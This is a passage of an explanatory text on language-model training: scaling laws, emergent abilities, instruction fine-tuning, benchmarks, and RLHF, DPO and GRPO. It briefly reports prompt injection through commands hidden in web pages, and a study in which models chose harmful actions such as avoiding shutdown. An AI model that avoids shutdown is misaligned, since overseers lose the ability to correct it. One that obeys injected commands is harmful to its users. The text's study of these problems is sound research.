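L is the average loss per token at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and it should correspond to the entropy of the text. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by using a finite network, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Researchers find the constants A, B, a, b and E by training many networks and fitting the formula to their losses.

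| Constant | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 | Standard error of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

For a network with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the corrected constants make A/Nᵃ 0.081 and B/Dᵇ 0.075, so the loss is 1.974. Doubling the data divides B/Dᵇ by 2 to the power 0.3658, or about 1.29, leaving 0.058. The loss falls from 1.974 to 1.957, and perplexity from 7.20 to 7.08. The next doubling would lower the loss by less, and unlimited data would reduce it only to 1.899.

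The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between parameters and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, because each token requires two per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Using 1% more parameters therefore leaves enough computing for about 1% less data. At the best split, this change would help as much as it hurts, which happens when a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.

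In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a tenfold increase in computing should go mostly into model size, with 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 networks and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had kept the same for every run. This made training on less data look less effective than it was.

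To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training an earlier model, Gopher, had taken about the same amount of computing, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests. The corrected formula also predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, 1.974 compared with 2.000 for Gopher.

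Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a widely used rule of thumb, although the formula published in the same 2022 paper implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed, and that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the errors worse. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods in the 2022 paper.

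Developers now deliberately exceed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, so developers train it on far more text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives the example of Gemma-7B, which Google trained on 6 trillion tokens, or about 857 per parameter. It adds that such training is even more useful when users let a model try each problem several times. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models with downloadable parameters had about 20 times the recommended ratio in August 2025.

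The formula gives a rough idea of the trade. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and about 1,875 training tokens for each. With the corrected constants, its loss would be 2.02, slightly higher than Chinchilla's, after about a fifth more computing in training. But every token it produces takes only about a ninth as much arithmetic. (The constants come from different training text, so only the comparison is informative.)

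Predictions far beyond the measured range are much less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the same formula to four published sets of training runs. They then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The curves' estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the spread came from imperfect fitting, but in a test with artificial data, two nearly optimal fits still differed by a factor of about 75.

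### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, but not which abilities it will have at that loss. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance but models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

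Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power.

| Chance of each digit | Chance of all five |
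|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.97 | 0.86 |

The left column improves steadily, but the right one stays low and then climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic, giving partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the sharp jumps became smooth curves. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable measure.

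This explains many of the reported cases, though all-or-nothing scores can still be the relevant ones. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is still wrong, and someone who knows only that small models fail at a task can't tell when larger ones will succeed. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also reported in 2024 that, even on measures that change smoothly, models stayed at chance on certain tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

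Changes within a single training run provide separate evidence. Induction heads form quickly enough to leave a visible bump in the loss curve. In grokking, accuracy rises suddenly, though the procedure behind it develops gradually.

The average loss can look smooth even when it falls in many small jumps. Rofin and colleagues cite a proposal by Eric Michaud and colleagues that networks learn increasingly rare skills as they are made larger and trained for longer. If each skill arrived abruptly but affected only one token in 100,000, as in the earlier example, it would lower the average loss by about 0.00002, far too little to see in the curve. To detect such jumps, researchers have to track the loss on particular kinds of token separately.

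## How a text predictor is taught to follow instructions

Pretraining gives a network many of the skills an assistant needs. But a base model uses them to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not a reply.

Following an instruction means producing a reply that does what it asks, whereas continuing a text that contains an instruction means producing whatever usually comes next in such a text. If an officer in a novel shouts "Open the gate!", the next sentence will probably describe a soldier opening it. If a user asks an assistant to translate "Open the gate!" into French, the right reply is a French sentence. The assistant has to follow the request to translate and treat the quoted order as the text to be translated.

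### What a base model does with a request

Suppose a user gives a base model one line, "Write a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit." The model may well continue like this:

> Write a function that converts miles to kilometres.
>
> Write a function that finds the largest number in a list.

This is correct as a prediction, because the sentence is typical of programming courses, where more exercises often follow it. Suppose further exercises follow in 60% of cases, code in 25%, and a student's complaint about an error message in 15%. A perfect predictor would match these proportions and write the function in only 25% of its attempts, even if it were able to write it every time.

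In an example OpenAI published in 2022, its base model GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The model continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang instead of answering.

The wording of the prompt affects how likely the model is to produce an answer. CSET got working code from a similar model because its prompt introduced the function as if the code came next. People who used early base models learned to write the beginning of a document that the answer would naturally continue. After fine-tuning, users no longer need to write prompts this way.

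### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters and works as follows.

1. A person, or another language model, writes a good reply to a request.
2. A program joins the request and the reply into one sequence. It adds role markers, which are special tokens that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers call this format a chat template.
3. The network predicts every token of the sequence in one pass, as in pretraining.
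4. The program computes the cross-entropy loss but counts only the tokens of the reply.
5. Backpropagation and the optimiser then change the parameters in the usual way.

For the request about temperatures, the training sequence could look like this:

| Part of the sequence | Scored? |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the user's turn | No |
| Write a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. | No |
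| A marker that ends the user's turn | No |
| A marker that opens the assistant's turn | No |
| def fahrenheit(c): return 1.8 * c + 32 | Yes |
| A marker that ends the assistant's turn | Yes |

If pₜ is the probability that the network gave to the correct token at position t, the loss for a sequence of T tokens is

L = −(m₁ ln p₁ + m₂ ln p₂ + … + m_T ln p_T) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T)

where mₜ is 1 for the tokens of the reply and 0 for all the others. With every m equal to 1, this would be the pretraining loss.

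Suppose the network still predicts more exercises and, at the start of the reply, gives "Write" a probability of 0.60 and "def", the correct token, 0.25. The gradient entries for their logits are then 0.60 for "Write" and 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for "def", so the update lowers the logit of "Write" and raises that of "def". After many such examples, the network predicts a reply after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

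Scoring the request too would train the network to write users' messages, which an assistant rarely needs to do. The request still influences the update, because corrections from the reply reach the request's positions through attention. The final marker is scored so that the network learns when to stop. Otherwise, it might write the function and then go on to another exercise.

In conversations with several exchanges, the loss usually covers all the assistant's turns. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fine-tuned a base model this way on 20,000 conversations. When people use the finished assistant, a program puts the same markers around their messages.

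Introducing the markers too early in training can cause problems. Ettinger and colleagues tried adding conversations with special marker tokens to the middle stages of Olmo 3's training. The base model then wrote the markers into its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49% to 0%. The score fell mainly because the scoring program could no longer pick out the answers, so the model's arithmetic was probably not much worse. When the researchers used ordinary words instead of the special tokens, the score was 46%. They therefore left the markers out until supervised fine-tuning.

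### FLAN and InstructGPT

In 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google took more than 60 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation and judging sentiment, and rewrote the examples as instructions. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on these to produce FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they held out whole types of task from the training. FLAN did better on these tasks than the same model without fine-tuning, so the training had carried over to kinds of instruction that FLAN had not been trained on.

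FLAN's tasks came from research benchmarks, and many of the answers were only a word or two long, whereas users ask for letters, summaries and advice. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 people to write replies to requests, many of which came from its own customers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with replies. It then trained the model further on people's rankings of its replies. Evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The InstructGPT model had both kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the written examples alone contributed.

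Developers still use the FLAN data. It made up about 5 billion tokens of Olmo 3's midtraining, although Ettinger and colleagues first had to remove many questions that also appeared in their benchmarks.

### The stages of Olmo 3

For the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters, the stages were as follows.

| Stage | Tokens | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 96.8% | Web pages (76%), academic documents (14%), code (7%), mathematics |
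| Midtraining | 100 billion | 1.6% | Web pages (27%), code (20%), mathematics (19%), questions with answers (14%), worked reasoning (8%), requests with replies (6%) |
| Long documents | 50 billion | 0.8% | Two thirds midtraining material, one third long academic documents |
| Post-training | About 45 billion | 0.7% | Requests with replies, pairs of better and worse replies, tasks for reinforcement learning |

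The last figure is the least certain. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives it for the whole Olmo 3 family, which includes several assistants. Some write out long reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct versions reply directly. A single assistant may need far fewer tokens. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues fine-tuned their own models of similar size on the Instruct version's 2.15 million conversations, plus some multiple-choice questions. Two passes through this material took about 4 billion tokens. By either figure, post-training accounts for less than 1% of the tokens.

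Post-training takes a larger share of the time, about 9 of 56 days for the 32-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering. Ettinger and colleagues had to run each stage several times to find good settings, and testing the model took longer because its answers were long.

The table also shows that the term "base model" can now include models that have had some instruction training. Midtraining included about 6 billion tokens of requests with replies, more than the 4 billion that Tice and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Adding this material and the worked reasoning to a trial version of the midtraining data raised the base model's average test score from 48.8 to 50.7, before any post-training.

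### Measuring whether a model follows instructions

Having people compare two replies to the same request is slow and expensive, and they may disagree. The benchmark IFEval avoids these problems by adding rules that a program can check. For example, a model might have to explain a concept using only lowercase letters, or without any commas. The score is the share of rules that the replies satisfy.

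IFBench works in the same way but uses kinds of rule that are not in IFEval. This makes it more of a held-out test, because developers now train on rules like IFEval's. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for models whose parameters anyone can download:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | 85.8 | 36.4 |
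| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | 85.3 | 57.7 |
| Apertus Instruct 70B | 70.4 | 26.0 |

The four models in the middle are almost equal on IFEval but range from 31 to 58 on IFBench. A high IFEval score can therefore reflect practice with particular rules more than a general ability to follow new ones. (IFBench comes from the same institute as Olmo 3, whose developers had good reason to train for such tests.)

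IFEval scores also shouldn't be measured against a baseline of zero, because a network can score well above that without pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues started with random parameters in a network of Olmo 3's design and raised its score to 26.6% without pretraining it. Some rules are easy to obey by accident. A string of nonsense may well satisfy a rule against commas, and the checking program doesn't test whether the response is any good.

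Rules about a whole reply are hard for a system that writes one token at a time. Suppose the network has learned to avoid commas and has only a 0.1% chance of writing one at each token. In a reply of 300 tokens, the chance of at least one comma is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Failure is even more likely when the reply must follow several rules at once.

Models can also follow the form of an instruction without doing the task. Laubrock asked base models and assistants to say in one word whether a text was written by a human or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model favoured the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. For some base models, the answer depended on which option the question named first. OLMo 2 classified 89% of a set of chat messages as AI-written with the options in one order, and none when the order was reversed.

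Another common failure is to obey an instruction found in the text the assistant was asked to process. An assistant asked only to summarise a web page may act on a command hidden in it. Role markers show where the user's turn begins and ends, but within that turn the network still has to distinguish the request from the text it applies to.

### Does post-training only bring out existing abilities?

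In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and replies. In their tests, people rated LIMA's replies as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers proposed that models acquire their knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training only teaches them which format to use when replying to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means adapting a model to what its users want.

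A thousand examples can't contain much of the knowledge in LIMA's replies, so the claim that this knowledge comes mostly from pretraining is well supported. The experiment doesn't show whether more post-training would have improved the replies. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 57% of cases, but GPT-4 differed from LIMA in pretraining as well as post-training.

Other researchers got base models to follow instructions with even less training. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues left a base model's parameters unchanged and used a carefully written prompt that included a few examples. John Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned base models on replies without the requests, and the models still followed instructions, though less well than models trained on both. They also got an unchanged base model to follow some instructions by adjusting its probabilities with a small hand-written program. The program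 made the end marker gradually more likely, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

These results suggest that base models already connect requests with suitable replies. They don't show that a network can learn this without examples, because pretraining text is full of them. The way web pages were selected for Olmo 3 probably increased the number of such examples. Ettinger and colleagues scored pages with a classifier whose examples of good text included forum explanations and chatbot conversations, then repeated the best pages up to seven times.

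### Counting the bits

A weakness of the hypothesis is that "knowledge", "abilities" and "format" have no exact meaning in it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a quantity they call task complexity. For a task T and a target score s,

C(T, s | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches s on T when it can use the model's parameters θ

Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length in general, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. The researchers built three kinds of program. One adds a compressed prompt, another contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them, and the third contains a small set of additional parameters.

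They applied these programs to models that had completed pretraining but not midtraining, so Olmo 3 had not yet received its 6 billion tokens of requests and replies. On GSM8K, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3 model to 72.2%, and well over half of those bits were the code needed to run the model. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the smaller Olmo 3 model reached its best score, 68.5%, with a larger program of about 3 megabytes, still a tiny fraction of its 24 terabytes of pretraining text.

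After ordinary post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, hardly changed the scores. Post-training had already produced most of the improvement that the longer programs gave the pretrained model. But post-training had also included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect.

The result supports the hypothesis in one sense, since it takes little extra information to get a pretrained model to do these tasks well. But it doesn't show that post-training adds no ability. The best IFEval score any of the programs reached with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 49.6% after pretraining and 70.5% after post-training.

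Critics of the hypothesis had already made a similar point. In 2024, Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores on many tasks keep rising with more fine-tuning examples, when they should level off quickly if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer by making the target score part of the definition. A model may need a few kilobytes to do a task fairly well and far more to do it as well as possible. This removes much of the disagreement, but whether the hypothesis holds for a task then depends on how high a score people want and how long a program they would still call short.

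### Represented but not used

If post-training only brings out what a model already has, it should mostly preserve the model's representations and change how the model uses them to answer. Laubrock tested this on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, using the question of whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

For each text, Laubrock recorded how much more probability the model gave to "AI" than to "human". If the model can tell the texts apart, this difference should usually be larger for an AI-written text than for a human-written one. Guessing would order such a pair correctly 50% of the time. Laubrock also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify authorship from the model's internal vectors. The following figures are for summaries of textbook chapters and are converted from Laubrock's sensitivity measure into the share of pairs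 ordered correctly.

| Source of the judgment | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probes (median) | Over 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, base model | 62% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base model | 47% |
| OLMo 2 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 36% |

The vectors contained the information, but the answers didn't reflect it properly. Fine-tuning made the answers less accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons across all models and types of text, with identical prompts before and after. Where intermediate versions were available, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages added little. However, the information was not hard to find, since a classifier that only counted words did about as well as the probes.

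To locate the change, Laubrock combined early layers from one version of a model with later layers from another, and copied internal vectors between versions. The parameters responsible were mainly in the early layers. By about the middle of the network, the effect had moved from the vectors for the text to those for the question and the answer cue, which come after it.

Post-training made several models much better at another task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The base models did this badly, although probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly using the models' vectors. In this case, post-training made an existing representation usable, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

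Laubrock considers the results on text representation largely consistent with the hypothesis. But the change also involved early layers, so it is more than a new style added at the end of the computation. The average effect on authorship is less certain than the repair of negated statements, because it varied with the prompt's wording and the texts are not public.

A few examples can determine the direction of such a change. In a further experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments on news articles to the 20,000 fine-tuning conversations. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts, but on chat messages it now tended to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The features that indicate AI writing in news apparently indicate human writing in chats.

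### The same fine-tuning, different assistants

Pretraining also affects what an assistant chooses to do. Tice and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. About 1% of one model's training text was generated documents in which AI systems behave well in risky situations. The test questions described such situations and offered two actions, one of them harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary base model chose the harmful action in 45% of cases, while the model trained on the extra documents chose it in 9%.

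Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between replies, but they behaved quite differently afterward. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action in 34% of cases, and the other model did so in 9%.

This fits the view that much of an assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining, and counts against the idea that fine-tuning alone decides how a model acts towards its users. The extra documents covered situations from the test questions, but the base model did equally well on a separate set of questions that the documents didn't cover. The safety examples in the fine-tuning data mostly concerned other problems, such as requests for dangerous information, so examples about the tested situations might have closed more of the gap.

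## Learning from scores on whole answers

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both supply a correct token at every position of a text that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answer, sampling one token after another as it does in ordinary use, and nobody supplies the correct next token. The complete answer receives one score, called the reward. Training then makes the tokens of that answer more or less probable, depending on the score.

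Supervised fine-tuning on the question "What is 17 × 24?" requires a worked solution, which the network learns to predict. Reinforcement learning requires only the answer, 408, and the model may reach it by a method that nobody has written down. The model also practices continuing from its own earlier output, including its mistakes.

The method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token solution about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward. Developers therefore start with a pretrained model, often one that has also had supervised fine-tuning.

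### Reward models

No program can reliably judge whether a letter of apology is good. People can, but training needs scores for far more answers than they have time to read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as a special model that imitates human evaluations. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

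People usually compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number, r_A or r_B, and a formula turns the difference into a probability:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This is softmax with two options. If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.73. If they did prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and gradient descent adjusts the reward model to reduce it. The reward model learns by supervised learning, and afterwards it scores the main model's answers without human help.

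The reward model's scores reflect the mistakes of the people who compared the answers. These people can't check every fact, and they may favour an answer because it is long, confident or flattering. The reward model also makes its own mistakes, especially on answers unlike the ones people compared. Such answers become more common during training because the main model's writing keeps changing. To limit this change, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the main model's probabilities move away from their starting values.

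### Training directly on pairs

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. The training program measures how far the logarithm of each reply's probability has moved since training began. If d₁ is this change for the preferred reply and d₂ for the rejected one, the loss is

L = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−β(d₁ − d₂))))

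where β is a constant that developers choose, often around 0.1. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. Once d₁ has risen to 2 and d₂ has fallen to −3, the loss is 0.47.

The replies can come from an existing collection, so the model doesn't have to write anything during training. By the definition above, this isn't quite reinforcement learning, though developers use it for much the same purpose.

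People or another language model choose the preferred reply, and training uses their choices even when they are wrong. Each pair records only which reply is better, so if both contain false statements, training still favours one of them. The loss depends only on the difference between d₁ and d₂, so it can decrease while both replies become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls more.

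### Automatic checks

A program can mark answers to some tasks. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, runs the model's code on test cases, or checks a stated constraint such as a word limit. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the reward for mathematics is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that coding systems have improved so fast partly because software tests clearly pass or fail, while writing is much harder to judge.

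A grading program checks only what its author thought to check. It may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Code can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests don't cover, and a reply can stay within the word limit and still be useless. In mathematics, flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right number and earns full marks.

### One update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to turn such scores into parameter changes. Suppose a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24. One ends in 408 and gets a reward of 1, while the other three end in 398 and get 0.

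1. The mean reward is 0.25.
2. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards lie from their mean, is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = 0.433.
3. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the relative scores. They are 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each of the others.
4. The training program treats every attempt as if it were training text and computes the gradient of −ln p for each token. It then multiplies the gradient by the attempt's relative score.

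In pretraining, the gradient entry for a logit was pᵢ − yᵢ, the predicted probability minus the correct answer. Here it is

A × (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where A is the relative score and yᵢ is 1 for the token that the model itself wrote. With A = 1, this would be ordinary training on the model's own text. A negative A reverses the direction, so the tokens of a failed attempt become less probable.

Suppose all four attempts begin "17 × 24 = 340 +", and the model gives "68" a probability of 0.3 of coming next and "58" a probability of 0.5. The correct attempt continues with "68" and the other three with "58".

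| Attempt | Relative score | Entry for "68" | Entry for "58" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | −1.21 | 0.87 |
| Each wrong one | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.29 |
| Average of all four | 0 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

The logit of "68" therefore rises and the logit of "58" falls. For tokens that no attempt used at this position, the four contributions cancel out. Backpropagation runs through the network but not through the marker, which only supplies a number that multiplies the gradient, so the marker can be any program.

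Full versions of GRPO also limit how much one update can change a token's probability. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves memory, but GRPO often requires many more attempts per question. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2%.

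The size of the relative scores depends on how many attempts succeed.

| Correct attempts out of four | Score of each correct one | Score of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

When success is rare in a group of answers, each success has a large effect on the model, but a group with no successes has no effect. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model is therefore most likely to learn nothing from the hardest problems, even though it has the most to learn from them.

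### One bit for a long answer

A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is, and it carries a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely beforehand. If a model passes a quarter of the time, each mark carries 0.81 bits on average, and if it passes 1% of the time, 0.08 bits. At 3.7 bits per token, 1,000 tokens of Reddit stories supply about 3,700 bits, but most of those concern choices of wording that hardly matter, while the mark concerns whether the answer is right.

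The mark also doesn't show which tokens earned it. A model may set off in the wrong direction, notice the mistake, start again and finish correctly. GRPO then multiplies the gradient for every token by the same positive number, including the tokens in the false start. Karpathy criticised reinforcement learning for this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, calling it "sucking supervision through a straw". He argued that a person who has solved a problem goes back over the solution and works out which parts went well. He still considers the earlier methods worse, because they only imitate people, whereas reinforcement learning can find solutions that no person would have thought of.

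Averaging over many attempts removes some of the noise, because false starts also occur in failed attempts, probably more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Suppose a quarter of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which gives it 20% of the time. In a large group, the relative scores then average +1.08 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. Training therefore favours sound reasoning overall, although a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.29.

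Marking every step would give more information. Karpathy thinks this is hard to automate, because it is unclear how much credit a partial solution deserves, and developers who use a language model as the judge run into the cheating described below.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k. The model makes k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one of them is correct. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, then

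pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a problem that a model solves 1% of the time, pass@1 is 0.01 and pass@256 is 0.92. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@256 shows roughly which problems it can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
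|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the base model solved more problems with 256 attempts. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition, given enough attempts. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the model solved 23 before training and 20 after, and only one of the 20 was a problem it had not solved before.

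Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models remain limited to what their base models can do. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every value of k. The fall in pass@256 seems to depend on the length of training. Of the six reinforcement learning methods compared, three ended slightly above the base model on the 821 problems and three slightly below. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in a newer model, but on only 30 problems. The trained version did better than the base model with few attempts and worse with many.

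One objection is that a model could find the right answer by luck in 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a problem as solved only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning to be correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

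Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky answers by reading solutions to the hardest problems themselves. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME. These samples are small, and errors are hard to catch by reading. One base-model solution that they print as correct reaches 73 through two errors that cancel out, using 1,924 for a sum that is 2,024 and 805 for one that is 905. The judge model in the other experiment can also miss such errors, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand.

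Pass@256 can fall even as a model gains new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Further updates can't raise it, but they keep concentrating probability on a few favoured solutions. In their experiment, three quarters of the training schedule raised average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

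When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They scored each wrong answer −1, so training could make wrong answers less probable even when every answer in a group was wrong. GRPO can't do this because it scores answers relative to others in the same group. Cai and colleagues dealt with all-wrong groups by first fine-tuning the model on a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability. Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the starting models', whereas ordinary training left it 0.5 points below. Part of this gain may come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can do.

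The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities comes from small models trained only on data the researchers created. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained networks with 100 million parameters on arithmetic stories that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. (This is a different Yue.) They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on stories of these lengths but didn't raise pass@128. On longer stories, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, but only if the practice problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, not much harder. Reinforcement learning could also extend the models' skills to a new subject if 1% of the pretraining text covered it, but 0.1% was too little.

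Other experiments with artificial tasks show both the gains and their limits. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and found solutions with new structures. In *OMEGA* (2025), the same kind of training improved single mathematical skills, but accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

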